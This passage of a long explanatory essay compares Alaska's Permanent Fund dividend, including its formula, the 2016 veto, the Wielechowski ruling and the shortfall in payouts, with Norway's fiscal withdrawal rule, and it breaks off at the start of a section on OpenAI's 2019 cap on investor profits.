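The constitution therefore bars spending the principal but does not require any minimum payout. Inflation can still erode the principal's real value, because the principal does not keep its realised gains unless the legislature moves money back from the reserve. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation reported that the legislature made no such transfer for fiscal year 2026, when it would have cost about $1.5 billion.

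### The formula step by step

The law calculates the dividend from the fund's net income, which leaves out gains on investments the fund still holds:

money for dividends = 50% × 21% × total net income of the last five fiscal years

dividend = (money for dividends − costs and other deductions) ÷ eligible residents

The formula takes 21 percent of the fund's total income over the last five years and halves it, which gives residents 52.5 percent of an average year's income. The amount before halving cannot exceed the latest year's income plus the balance of the earnings reserve. To be eligible, a person generally must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year.

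The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's financial history lists net incomes of $3,305 million, $3,106 million, $7,962 million, $4,544 million and $2,491 million for the five years used to calculate the 2023 dividend. They total $21,408 million. Twenty-one percent of that is $4,496 million, and half of that is $2,248 million. The state paid 624,354 people that year, so the formula gives $3,600 each before deductions.

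Averaging over five years keeps one bad year from wiping out the dividend, but it also lets a crash lower payments for years. In 2012 each resident received only $878, the full amount under the formula.

The net income used to calculate the dividend depends partly on when the fund's managers sell investments. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2018, net income nearly doubled, from $3.2 billion to $6.3 billion, while the fund's value rose about 9 percent. A manager who wanted small dividends could keep investments that had gained value, much as a trustee can cut a widow's income by buying growth shares. The fund corporation's stated aim is the best return for the risk it takes, regardless of the effect on net income, and the dividend's problems have had other causes.

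### Why Hammond wanted a dividend

In 1980 the legislature approved a dividend that rose with each year a person had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 for treating newer residents unequally. The state switched to equal payments and sent out the first dividends, of $1,000 each, that year.

Hammond's case for the dividend was partly political. He expected later politicians to want the fund's money, and savings that everyone owns collectively have few defenders. If residents received a cheque from the earnings each year, any politician who raided the fund would be taking money from every voter, and they would punish him.

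Most payout rules protect beneficiaries by taking money away from the manager, but Hammond also wanted the dividend to give residents a reason to watch the money left in the fund. A resident who never reads the fund's accounts will still notice if her cheque is half the size of last year's.

For a long time he seemed to be right. In September 1999 the state held an advisory vote on using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. Opponents warned that the plan would reduce the 2001 dividend by a projected $516 a person. About 83 percent of voters voted no. The result did not bind the legislature, but the state kept paying the formula amount until 2015, when the dividend reached $2,072.

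### The 2016 veto

When Governor Bill Walker announced the 2015 dividend, he warned people about the state's finances. The price of oil had collapsed, and oil had paid for most of the state government.

In May 2016 the legislature passed a budget that moved an estimated $1.362 billion from the earnings reserve to the dividend fund, in line with the formula. In June Governor Walker crossed out that figure and wrote in $695.65 million. Overriding him required the votes of three-quarters of the legislature's members, who met in July but did not vote on an override. Each eligible resident received $1,022. An opinion column in the Alaska Watchman (2026) gives the formula amount for that year as $2,052.

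The money Walker withheld with his veto stayed in the earnings reserve. Residents had come to regard it as theirs, but the legislature could now use it for anything.

### Wielechowski v. State

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators, Rick Halford and Clem Tillion, sued. Under the dividend law, the fund corporation "shall" transfer the money each year. The plaintiffs argued that this made the transfer automatic, so the legislature did not need to approve it in a budget and a governor had no budget item to veto.

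Alaska's constitution forbids the state to earmark its revenue for a particular purpose. The convention delegates who wrote it considered earmarking "a fiscal evil" because it would stop the legislature and governor from weighing all kinds of spending against one another every year. The state could not have reserved oil money for the Permanent Fund under this ban, so the 1976 amendment added an exception. The ban now applies "except as provided in section 15", the section that created the fund.

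Wielechowski relied on the second sentence of that section, under which the fund's income goes to the general fund unless the law provides otherwise, as the dividend statute did. He argued that the whole section was exempt from the ban, so the legislature could permanently earmark the income for dividends.

In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It read "provided" to mean supplied. Section 15 itself supplies one earmark, which protects the 25 percent of mineral revenue that goes into the fund. Its second sentence only allows the legislature to put the fund's income somewhere other than the general fund, such as the earnings reserve, until it decides how to spend that income, so the constitution does not protect payments out of the fund.

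The court also looked for signs that anyone in 1976 had meant to allow a larger exception to the budget rules. A House committee report had listed a dividend among the possible uses of the income, but the legislature could pay one through the normal budget. The ballot summary told voters that the legislature could spend the income unless a law said otherwise. The court thought that such a large exception would have caused some public discussion, and it found none.

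Some evidence supported the other side. In 1980 the attorney general had concluded that the legislature probably could make dividends automatic, but warned that the courts might disagree. The court had described the transfer as automatic in 1994, though it explained in 2017 that nobody had asked it to decide the point in the earlier case. And the legislature had approved the money in every budget since 1982, apparently because it doubted that the law alone was enough.

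Wielechowski also objected to how Walker had used his veto. The court replied that a governor may reduce a sum of money but may not change its purpose, and that Walker had only reduced the sum. It had already upheld a veto of bonuses for elderly residents, which, like the dividend, were required by statute.

The court concluded that, unless Alaskans amend the constitution, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs." The payout formula specifies a base, a rate and a recipient, but no one can enforce it. It had lasted 34 years only because it had political support.

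The ruling also made it easier for a governor to reduce the dividend than to raise it. A governor can cut it alone and needs only a quarter of the legislature, plus one vote, to sustain the cut, but cannot add money to it. Mike Dunleavy sought larger dividends both as a state senator and as governor. His *Sponsor Statement SB 1 & 2 PFD Restoration Act* explains the bills he wrote in the senate to pay everyone the missing part of the 2016 dividend, about $1,030 each. He then ran for governor on a promise to follow the formula, and won. In January 2019 he proposed paying residents $3,678 each for the cuts of the previous three years, the Associated Press (2019) reported. The legislature never paid a full formula dividend while he was governor.

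### The market-value draw

In 2017 the legislature stopped using the formula even as a starting point. It approved about $670 million for dividends, or $1,100 a person, instead of roughly $1.5 billion (Anchorage Daily News, 2017). The next year it passed a law governing how much the state takes from the earnings reserve for all purposes.

The law sets the yearly withdrawal, called a percent-of-market-value draw, at a percentage of the fund's average value over the first five of the last six fiscal years, so the state knows the amount a year ahead. The rate began at 5.25 percent and is now 5 percent. For fiscal year 2027, which began in July 2026, the average value is $79.9 billion and the draw is $4.0 billion.

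Unlike the 5 percent floor for US private foundations, the draw is a spending ceiling, meant to keep politicians from emptying the reserve. It does not set how much of the draw should go to residents. Walker's original bill would have paid residents $1,000 each for two years, and after that divided among them a fifth of the draw plus a fifth of the general fund's oil royalties. The State of Alaska expected that formula to produce dividends of about $1,000. The legislature adopted the draw without a new dividend formula and left the old one in law.

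Alaska therefore has two conflicting laws. Since 2018 the draw from the Permanent Fund has gone into the general fund, and the legislature decides how much to pay in dividends. The old dividend formula would take about $2.65 billion, or 66 percent, of the fiscal 2027 draw, which also provides more than half of the money that the state can spend as it likes.

The Permanent Fund dividend (PFD) took 37.6 percent of the draw in fiscal year 2019, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025). It took half in fiscal year 2023 and a quarter in each of the next two years. For fiscal year 2027, its share is about 17 percent.

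### What residents lost

Brad Keithley points out in *What would the amount of the PFD have been* that no government office publishes what the formula would have paid. Keithley runs Alaskans for Sustainable Budgets, a project that campaigns against dividend cuts, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the fund's published income.

For the years from 2019 on, the table divides the formula total by the number of people paid, using the 2024 number for the last two years, and subtracts $100 a person for costs and other deductions, about the same as in 2016. The 2017 figure is from press reports at the time, and the 2018 figure is Dunleavy's $3,678 minus the gaps for 2016 and 2017. The amounts paid through 2024 are from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

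| Year | Under the formula | Paid | Paid as share of formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $2,052 | $1,022 | 50% |
| 2017 | about $2,300 | $1,100 | 48% |
| 2018 | about $3,000 | $1,600 | 53% |
| 2019 | about $2,900 | $1,606 | 55% |
| 2020 | about $2,900 | $992 | 34% |
| 2021 | about $3,800 | $1,114 | 29% |
| 2022 | about $4,100 | $3,284, including $662 energy relief | 80% |
| 2023 | about $3,500 | $1,312 | 37% |
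| 2024 | about $3,600 | $1,702, including $298 energy relief | 47% |
| 2025 | about $4,100 | $1,000 | 24% |
| 2026 | about $4,100 | $1,200, including $200 energy relief | 29% |
| Total | about $36,400 | $15,932 | 44% |

Over eleven years, the loss comes to about $20,400 a person, or 56 percent. The $32,683 figure in the Alaska Watchman column is higher because it includes the returns people would have earned by investing every missing dollar in an S&P 500 index fund and leaving it there, which few people who need the money would have done.

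Even the largest dividend ever paid, $3,284 in 2022, was less than the formula amount. KMXT (2025) reported that the $1,000 dividend of 2025 was the smallest ever when adjusted for inflation.

Part of the $20,400 is still in the fund, because the money the state withheld in 2016 and 2017 stayed there. It has helped to raise later incomes and therefore the later formula amounts in the table. After 2018, withheld money mostly stopped staying in the fund. The full draw left the earnings reserve each year, and the state used the part residents did not receive to pay for services.

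The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) records that Governor Dunleavy's budget asked for $2.3659 billion for the 2026 dividend. He had to rely on a forecast because the last of the five fiscal years used in the formula had not ended. The fund's net income for that year turned out to be $8.2 billion, which would have raised the formula amount to about $2.65 billion.

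In April the House Finance Committee backed a dividend of roughly $3,800. Paying it would have used almost half of the state's $3 billion rainy day fund and required three-quarters of both chambers to agree, according to KYUK's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The House settled for $992.4 million, or about $1,500 a person. The Senate wanted $1,000, and the final budget provided $674.1 million for a dividend of that size. The state could add $200 for energy costs because the war in Iran had pushed oil prices far above the forecast (Juneau Independent, 2026).

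Voters can still get a larger dividend in election years, but they have not been able to restore the payout rule. The legislature paid more in 2022, 2024 and 2026 than in the year before each, and Brooks noted the pattern in the Juneau Empire.

### Is the formula affordable, and who pays for the cuts?

Fortune (2025) reported that most lawmakers consider the formula unaffordable. Paying it in full in 2026 would have cost about $1.8 billion more than the state spent on dividends and energy payments. That difference is larger than the budget of either the state's education department ($1.4 billion) or its health department ($1.1 billion). Without new revenue, a legislature that paid the full amount would have to make enormous cuts in services or use up the state's savings within about two years.

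But Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. The state could afford the formula if it adopted either tax or reduced services. Critics of the first cuts wanted the legislature to reduce spending or raise taxes on oil companies before it lowered dividends.

Critics of the dividend cut also call it a tax. Keithley compares it with the income tax that an employer withholds from wages, since the government takes the money before the person receives it. The Wielechowski ruling makes this legally doubtful, because residents have no right to a dividend that the legislature has not approved. But the cut has the same effect on a household as a tax, and an unusual one, because every eligible person loses the same amount.

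In 2026 the dividend cut was about $2,900 per person. A family of four lost $11,600, which is 23 percent of an income of $50,000 but 2.3 percent of an income of $500,000. Because a cut takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, has called it "the most regressive tax ever proposed." Oil companies and people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere lose nothing, and they benefit when the state uses the money in place of taxes.

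Who bears the cost of a dividend cut also depends on what the state would otherwise have done. If it had closed schools and clinics, poor families might have lost more than their dividends. If it had introduced an income tax, they would have been much better off. Replacing $1.8 billion through taxes would cost about $2,400 per resident, so the average family would pay back most of its larger dividend. Low earners would gain, high earners would lose, and nonresident workers would pay part of the bill. The dispute is therefore much more about how Alaskans should divide the cost of their government than about whether the fund can support a dividend.

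The state could protect the poor at lower cost by paying only them. House Bill 209, by Representative Zack Fields, would fix the dividend at $1,000 and exclude individuals earning more than $50,000 and couples earning more than $100,000. Must Read Alaska, a conservative site, objected that this would replace a share of the oil wealth with a welfare payment. Hammond's argument also depended on everyone receiving the cheque. Under the bill, better-off residents, who tend to vote more, would no longer have a reason to defend the dividend.

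### Walker's $10,000 buyout

In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend in exchange for a single payment of $10,000 to each eligible resident. Stone (2026) reported in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* that Walker and his running mate, Randy Hoffbeck, saw this as a large step toward closing the state's budget gap. According to a column in the Juneau Independent, the state would ask the next year's dividend applicants whether they wanted the deal, and if a majority said yes, Walker would send the legislature a bill.

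If there were as many recipients as in 2024, the buyout would cost about $6.2 billion. The earnings reserve could cover this, because in mid-2026 it held $10.6 billion in realised earnings beyond the amount set aside for the next draw. But the payment would be more than one and a half times the annual draw allowed by law, so the legislature would have to exceed its own limit.

For the resident, $10,000 equals ten years of dividends at $1,000, or about two and a half years at the formula amount. If she invested it at 5 percent, she would earn $500 a year, half of the $1,000 dividend she gave up. An older person, or one with high-interest debts, might still take the money. A child would give up perhaps 70 years of payments, and Alaskans not yet born would get nothing, although Hammond had created the fund partly for them.

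The case for the buyout is that cash may be worth more than a promise the legislature breaks every year. The buyout would also free the legislature from a quarrel that takes up much of every session. By August, though, Walker was campaigning on a plan to pay a dividend, according to the headline of Stone's (2026) interview, *Former Alaska Gov. Bill Walker wants to boost development, stabilize finances*. In November Alaskans elected Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat and former legislator, as governor (Brooks, 2026, *Gov.-elect Kreiss-Tomkins calls for pause on additional AIDEA action after multimillion-dollar moves*).

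### Putting a rule in the constitution

After *Wielechowski*, only a constitutional amendment can make the dividend binding. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each legislative chamber and then approval by a majority of voters.

The fund's trustees want an amendment for a different reason. At present the state can draw only on the earnings reserve, and if a run of bad years emptied it, both dividends and services would suddenly lose their largest source of money, even with tens of billions in the principal. The trustees would merge the two accounts and write a limit on the yearly draw into the constitution. An explanatory paper, *The Impact of Constitutionalizing the POMV and Capping the Draw*, states that the legislature would still set the dividend as it pleased. (POMV stands for percent of market value.)

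Keithley opposes a merger without other changes because it would let the state keep drawing in years when investments had earned too little, spending principal that is now protected. The risk depends on the percentage drawn. In its 2023 projections, the fund corporation assumed that investments would earn 4.7 percent a year above inflation. The 5 percent draw is based on past values, which are usually lower than the current one, so the $4.0 billion draw for fiscal year 2027 is about 4.7 percent of the fund's mid-2025 value. New oil royalties also add a little to the fund. On those assumptions the draw is roughly sustainable, with almost no margin if returns are lower.

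In January 2026 Dunleavy proposed merging the accounts and guaranteeing the dividend. His amendment would have limited withdrawals to 5 percent of average value and sent half of each withdrawal to residents "without legislative approval", in the words of the State of Alaska's *Fiscal Note Analysis* (2026). This would have removed the yearly vote and the governor's chance to veto. The Juneau Empire (2026) reported that he paired the amendment with a tighter cap on state spending and a temporary 4 percent sales tax in the summer months.

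The equal split was a concession by the formula's best-known supporter. Half of the fiscal 2027 draw is $2.0 billion, or about $3,200 a person, compared with about $4,100 under the formula. The smaller dividend would still be far more than the legislature has been willing to pay. A columnist in the Juneau Independent supported merging the accounts but criticized the guarantee because it would put the dividend, which he estimated at $3,300 in 2028, beyond the legislature's control. Earmarking has long drawn this objection. If oil prices crashed, the state would have to cut schools, prisons and medical care while still paying out half of the draw in dividends.

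In 2021, Kreiss-Tomkins helped lead a bipartisan group of legislators that recommended working toward the equal split as part of a package with a new spending limit. Keithley (2026) writes in *The fiscal amendment* that the governor-elect intends to push for a change to the fund's clause in the constitution. According to Keithley, Kreiss-Tomkins told a voter guide that he would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a compromise that also restructured the fund, rewrote the formula and raised new revenue. That falls short of a promise, and Keithley is trying to persuade him to go further.

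Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, would accept the equal split if the constitution guaranteed it and also capped state spending. Using the fund's September 2026 projections, he estimates that the split would pay residents about 29 percent less than the formula in fiscal years 2028 to 2036, or $975 million less a year on average. But a guaranteed $3,200 is worth more to residents than a formula that in practice has given them $1,000.

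The protection an amendment gave would depend on its wording as much as on the percentage. In 2022 a House committee took up a version of Kreiss-Tomkins's amendment that would have required the legislature to pay dividends under a formula set by ordinary law. That would have stopped lawmakers from ignoring the formula, as they have since 2017, but a simple majority could still have rewritten it to pay $500. If the constitution fixed the share at half of the draw, lawmakers would need voters' consent to change it. They would also have to find about $1.2 billion a year more for dividends than they spent in 2026, so any such amendment probably depends on whether Alaskans will accept a tax.

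## Norway's fiscal rule

Norway also puts its oil money in a fund, but unlike Alaska it pays no dividend, and no citizen has a right to a payment. The money the government takes from the fund goes into the state budget. The fiscal rule sets a ceiling on how much it takes over time, which protects future Norwegians from the present ones who elect the government.

The Government Pension Fund Global was worth 21,258 billion kroner at the start of 2026. That is a little over $2 trillion, or about 3.8 million kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

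### How the money goes in and comes out

The state's net cash flow from oil and gas goes into the fund. Most of it comes from taxes on oil companies and from the state's own stakes in the industry. The government draws up a budget in which non-oil spending exceeds non-oil revenue. The Storting, Norway's parliament, votes a transfer from the fund to cover this gap, which economists call the non-oil deficit.

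Finansdepartementet's *Revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026* (2026), the finance ministry's May update of the budget, puts non-oil spending for the year at 2,190.7 billion kroner and non-oil revenue at 1,724.3 billion. The fund covers the difference of 466.4 billion. The ministry expects 685.6 billion of oil money to go into the fund, so it would gain about 219 billion before investment returns.

Under the rule, withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected real return, which is its expected return after inflation. The ministry now estimates this at 3 percent a year. Suppose a fund of 100 earns 5 percent in a year when prices rise 2 percent. If the government takes 3, it leaves 102, which buys what 100 bought a year earlier. If the estimate is right, later generations can withdraw the same real amount every year.

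The government does not have to hit 3 percent each year. In a recession, tax receipts fall and more people claim unemployment benefits, so the non-oil deficit grows even if no minister has decided anything. The ministry therefore measures withdrawals by the structural non-oil deficit, which removes the effects of the business cycle and some one-off items:

structural non-oil deficit = non-oil deficit + unusually high interest and central bank income + one-off accounting effects + cyclical gains in taxes and unemployment benefits

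For 2026, the structural deficit is 466.4 + 14.8 + 87.1 + 10.7 = 579.0 billion kroner. The largest correction, 87.1 billion, is for a change in how employers pass on the tax they withhold from wages, which brought two payments into January. Without that correction, the government could have spent the extra payment and reported no increase in its use of the fund. The structural deficit is 2.7 percent of the fund's value at the start of the year, and the transfer is 2.2 percent.

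### A guideline without an enforcer

The percentage is a political guideline that a Labour government under Jens Stoltenberg proposed in 2001 and most of the Storting supported. The Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, an English chapter of the original budget, calls it a "fiscal guideline", and the Norwegian text of the May update calls it a "langsiktig rettesnor" (long-term guideline).

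A 2005 act of parliament governs the fund. It requires the state's net oil revenue to go into the fund and allows withdrawals only through transfers to the budget that the Storting has approved. The act does not specify what percentage can be withdrawn, so a majority could lawfully vote to take out 6 percent next year, and no citizen could go to court to stop it.

The government also controls the rate, because the limit depends on its own forecast of the fund's return. If the ministry raised its forecast from 3 percent to 4, the limit for 2026 would rise from 638 billion kroner to 850 billion. The government would still be following the rule, although later generations might find that the forecast had been too optimistic.

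Norwegian governments have mostly followed their fiscal rule, even though it has much weaker legal standing than Alaska's dividend formula, a statute that the legislature has ignored since 2017.

### What governments have withdrawn

The expected return, which sets the ceiling, was 4 percent from 2001. In 2017 the government lowered it to 3 percent, starting with the 2018 budget. The table shows the structural deficits in the May update as a share of the fund's value at the start of each year. Mainland GDP is Norway's output excluding oil, gas and international shipping, and the ministry uses its long-run trend.

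| Year | Fund at start of year, billion kroner | Structural non-oil deficit, billion kroner | Percent of fund | Percent of mainland GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 387 | 14.9 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 2006 | 1,390 | 41.9 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 2011 | 3,081 | 92.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 2016 | 7,461 | 203.7 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 2017 | 7,510 | 216.6 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| 2018 | 8,484 | 206.2 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 2019 | 8,243 | 232.8 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
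| 2020 | 10,086 | 361.7 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| 2021 | 10,907 | 343.5 | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 12,355 | 324.7 | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| 2023 | 12,413 | 359.3 | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| 2024 | 15,761 | 412.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| 2025 | 19,735 | 510.6 | 2.6 | 11.6 |
| 2026 | 21,258 | 579.0 | 2.7 | 12.6 |

Withdrawals exceeded the rule's 4 percent ceiling in its early years. Share prices fell around the world soon after the rule began, and the fund started 2003 with only about 609 billion kroner. That year's structural deficit of 33.1 billion was about 5.4 percent of the fund. Growth in the fund, rather than sharp cuts, brought withdrawals back under the limit. They stayed close to 42 billion kroner a year from 2005 to 2007.

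In the financial crisis, the structural deficit rose from 52.1 billion kroner in 2008 to 86.6 billion in 2009. The fund began 2009 at about 2,275 billion, so by current figures the government took about 3.8 percent of it and stayed within the rule. The government had been prepared to break the rule, because in its budget for 2010 the ministry expected a structural deficit of 7.8 percent of mainland GDP, which would have been far more than 4 percent of the fund. The ministry now puts that year's deficit at 4.6 percent of mainland GDP.

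Withdrawals breached the limit more clearly during the pandemic. They rose by 129 billion kroner in 2020, to 3.6 percent of the fund, and were still slightly above 3 percent in 2021. The rule allows this in a severe downturn as long as governments take less in better years, which they did. Since 2018, withdrawals have exceeded 3 percent by about 75 billion kroner in those two years and fallen short of it by about 323 billion in the other seven. The ceiling has therefore not eroded over the period as a whole, if erosion means taking more money than the limit allows.

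The cut in the withdrawal limit from 4 percent to 3 is unusual because governments seldom tighten limits on their own spending. But the government was already withdrawing only 2.9 percent in 2017, so it could lower the limit without cutting spending.

### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

In October 2025 the government proposed using 579.4 billion kroner in 2026, or 2.8 percent of the fund. The Storting raised this to 584.0 billion, and in May 2026 the ministry revised it to 579.0 billion, or 2.7 percent. The percentage fell mainly because the fund started the year 758 billion kroner above the 20,500 billion assumed in the original budget, rather than because of spending restraint. Even the Storting's 584.0 billion would have rounded to 2.7 percent of the fund's actual value.

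A year earlier, a larger fund had made room for military aid to Ukraine. The Storting's original budget for 2025 used 492.3 billion kroner, which the ministry then counted as 2.7 percent of the fund. During the year it added about 50 billion for Ukraine, which raised the total to 542.4 billion. Because the fund had started 2025 larger than expected, the new total was still 2.7 percent. Had the earlier estimate of the fund's value been right, it would have been about 3 percent. (Higher tax revenue and lower spending than planned later brought the figure down to 510.6 billion.)

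Stoltenberg, now finance minister, presented the 2027 budget on 7 October 2026 (Stortinget, *Statsbudsjettet 2027*, 2026). It would use 608.4 billion kroner, again 2.7 percent of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). By then the government expected to use 583.4 billion in 2026, somewhat more than it had expected in May (Reuters in Al Bayan, 2026). After inflation, the increase for 2027 is only 4.9 billion. The Labour government, which lacks a majority, reached a budget settlement with four other parties on 25 November (*Budsjettavtale om statsbudsjettet for 2027*, 2026).

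### Why spending can grow under a fixed ceiling

Between 2001 and 2026, withdrawals fell from 3.8 percent of the fund to 2.7 percent, but rose from 1.2 percent of the mainland economy to 12.6 percent. Both are possible because the fund grew much faster than the economy:

withdrawals ÷ mainland GDP = (withdrawals ÷ fund) × (fund ÷ mainland GDP)

In 2001 the fund was worth about 31 percent of a year's mainland GDP, so a withdrawal of 3.85 percent of the fund equaled 1.2 percent of mainland GDP. By 2026 the fund was worth 4.62 times mainland GDP, and a withdrawal of 2.72 percent equaled 12.6 percent of mainland GDP. A withdrawal of exactly 3 percent in 2026 would equal 13.9 percent.

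The fund also pays for a growing share of government spending. *Fiscal policy in 2026* reports that the fund covered 21.5 percent of budget spending in 2024 and that the government planned for it to cover 26.8 percent in 2026.

According to the ministry's October 2025 projection, the fund grew by more than 4,700 billion kroner between the start of 2024 and the start of 2026, and about 80 percent of that growth came from investment returns. Exchange rates also affect the fund's reported value, because it invests abroad and the ministry measures it in kroner. If foreign currencies rose 10 percent against the krone, the fund would be worth about 2,100 billion kroner more and the 3 percent limit would rise by 64 billion kroner, but the fund could buy no more abroad than before.

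The share of GDP for 2026 fell from 13.2 percent in the budget the Storting adopted to 12.6 percent in the May update, mainly because Statistics Norway had revised its GDP estimates upward. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026* (2026), the two figures are not directly comparable.

The growth effect will probably reverse after the oil money stops. If the government then spends the whole real return each year, the fund's buying power will stay constant while the economy keeps growing. With growth of 1.5 percent a year, withdrawals will halve as a share of the economy in about 47 years.

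### Is the growing dependence a form of erosion?

The principal is safe by the rule's own standard. Holding withdrawals at 1.2 percent of mainland GDP forever would also be hard to justify, because present Norwegians own part of the fund too, and nearly all the gains would go to later generations, who will probably be richer anyway.

The risk is that the fund shrinks. If it fell 30 percent from its value at the start of 2026, the 3 percent limit would drop by 191 billion kroner, or 4.2 percent of mainland GDP, to 446 billion. Withdrawals of 579 billion would then be 3.9 percent of the fund, and the government would have to cut spending or raise more revenue by a total of 133 billion, about 6 percent of non-oil spending, to get back to the limit. A 30 percent fall in 2001, when the limit was 4 percent, would have lowered it by less than 5 billion kroner, or 0.4 percent of mainland GDP.

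The fund's value often swings widely. In March 2026, after the war in Iran unsettled markets, the fund was worth almost 1,200 billion kroner less than at the start of the year. By early May it had recovered about three-quarters of the loss.

The ministry says that after a large fall in the fund's value, the government should reduce withdrawals over several years so that hospitals and schools do not suffer from every drop in share prices. This is sensible if prices recover, but if they don't, the government will spend several years taking more than the fund can sustain, and the ministry has set no deadline for returning to 3 percent. In *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the ministry suggested that it might be useful to study other ways of applying the guideline when the fund's value changes a lot.

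Withdrawals will exceed 3 percent in recessions and after market falls, so they have to be lower the rest of the time. The ministry estimates that withdrawing about 2.7 percent in normal years would result in an average of 3 percent. The budget is therefore closer to the ceiling than it looks. The Ministry of Finance's *Key figures in the National Budget for 2026* (2025) pointed out that the 2.8 percent in the original proposal was below the expected return. It was also slightly above the ministry's figure for a normal year, when the ministry saw no need to stimulate the economy and registered unemployment was about 2 percent.

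The OECD judged in 2026 that Norway's fiscal policy "remains expansionary", especially because of relief measures after the conflict in the Middle East. In March the Storting cut fuel taxes at a cost of 5.5 billion kroner, and higher power prices added 10 billion to the cost of electricity support. The finance ministry replies, in effect, that government spending does not always raise demand in Norway by the same amount. Using its models, it estimates that the 2026 budget has a neutral effect on the economy, although the structural deficit rises by 0.9 percent of mainland GDP. Some of the money buys weapons from Ukrainian factories, which adds little to demand in Norway but reduces the fund as much as spending at home does.

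Money that comes easily can also make spending harder to reduce. Between 2015 and 2024, the number of Norwegian children under six fell by about 11 percent. The ministry calculated that kindergartens needed 8.3 billion kroner less, but local governments spent 5.7 billion more. A comparison of 356 municipalities found that those with higher incomes and larger reserves adjusted least to having fewer children. Some may have wanted better kindergartens, but the pattern resembles what Jensen described in oil companies with too much cash. A limit on total withdrawals does not ensure that municipalities spend their share well.

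Pressure on the ceiling will probably increase. Finansdepartementet's *Nasjonalbudsjettet 2026* (2025) projects that withdrawals can keep growing for a few years, but more slowly than Norwegians are used to. After paying for an ageing population, defence and other firm commitments, the government expects to have only 3 to 7 billion kroner a year left for anything new. In the longer term, it expects the spending it considers most important to grow faster than revenue.

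### Why governments have kept to the rule

One common explanation for why the rule has lasted is that the parties agree on it. Governments of the left and right have both used it since 2001. Its hardest political test came in 2013, when the Progress Party, which had long wanted to spend more oil money than the rule allowed, joined a Conservative-led government. Yet the party's leader, Siv Jensen, was finance minister when the government lowered the ceiling to 3 percent.

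Jensen never had to choose between following the rule and having a larger budget. The structural deficit grew from 126.6 billion kroner in 2013 to 232.8 billion in 2019, and withdrawals in 2019 were still below 3 percent of the fund. Parties find it easier to agree on a limit that rises every few years.

The growth of the fund therefore explains much of the rule's success. When the fund did badly in the early 2000s, governments exceeded the ceiling for several years and relied on new oil money and rising markets to get back under it. Norway has not had to follow the rule through a long decline in the fund. Such a decline would be far more painful now than the losses of the early 2000s were, because the fund pays for more than a quarter of the budget.

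Growth can't be the whole explanation, though. Withdrawals fell by 37 billion kroner between 2020 and 2022, while the fund gained almost 2,300 billion. Some of the fall came from the end of pandemic support, but a government determined to spend up to the limit could have used another 46 billion in 2022. Governments in the years around 2006 also didn't treat the fund's rapid growth as a reason to spend up to 4 percent.

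Publishing the figures probably helps too. Each budget gives withdrawals as a percentage of the fund, and newspapers report that percentage the morning the budget comes out. The ministry also prints a table of its past forecasts for each year since 2010, so anyone can see how far off they were.

Outsiders cannot check the structural deficit as they could check a bank transfer, because it depends on the ministry's changing estimate of what taxes would have been in an ordinary year. The estimated structural deficit for 2010 fell by 3.2 percent of mainland GDP after the first forecast, mostly within two years. The figure for 2021 rose from 9.4 percent to 12.3 percent, then fell to 9.6 percent. From 2027, the ministry will also calculate the structural deficit differently. If a government wanted to hide a breach, changing the tax adjustments would attract less attention than raising the 3 percent.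 The large revisions are no sign of manipulation, however, since the first forecast for 2010 made the deficit look worse than later estimates did.

A simpler reason may matter as much as any of these. Politicians seem to find it easier to limit what they withdraw from a fund than to pass the money on to others. A Norwegian government that follows the rule still spends all the money it withdraws, whereas Alaska's legislature has less to spend on services whenever it pays a larger dividend. In recent years, Alaska's legislators have taken their full 5 percent draw from the fund while cutting residents' share of that draw.

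### What a cheque for each Norwegian would change

If the government divided the 579 billion kroner for 2026 equally, each person would receive about 103,000 kroner. To make up for the money missing from the budget, the government would have to raise taxes on the mainland economy by more than a third or cut services by more than a quarter. Many families would pay back much of what they received.

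Norwegians already receive the benefit in other forms. For example, the 2026 budget caps the price of a kindergarten place at 1,200 kroner a month and offers households electricity at a fixed 40 øre (0.40 kroner) per kilowatt-hour before taxes. A parent with a small child gains much more from these measures than a childless tenant with a low power bill, but neither can require the state to continue them, and the Storting could change either measure next year.

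A cash dividend would give residents a reason to defend the fund, as Hammond hoped it would in Alaska, but in Norway it might also weaken the ceiling. Voters who received 103,000 kroner a year would have a reason to support a party that promised 150,000, which would take about 4 percent of the fund each year. The cost would fall mostly on people too young to vote or not yet born.

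## Payout promises and proposals for AI wealth

Norway collected oil money for years before it adopted its fiscal rule, while the people who want to share AI wealth are trying to agree on rules before most of the profit is made. Early agreement is easier because a company gives up little by promising part of a fortune it may never make. But if it makes the fortune, it will have a much stronger reason to change the promise, and the intended beneficiaries may have no right to object.

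### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership to raise money and capped investors' returns. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, which also controlled the partnership.

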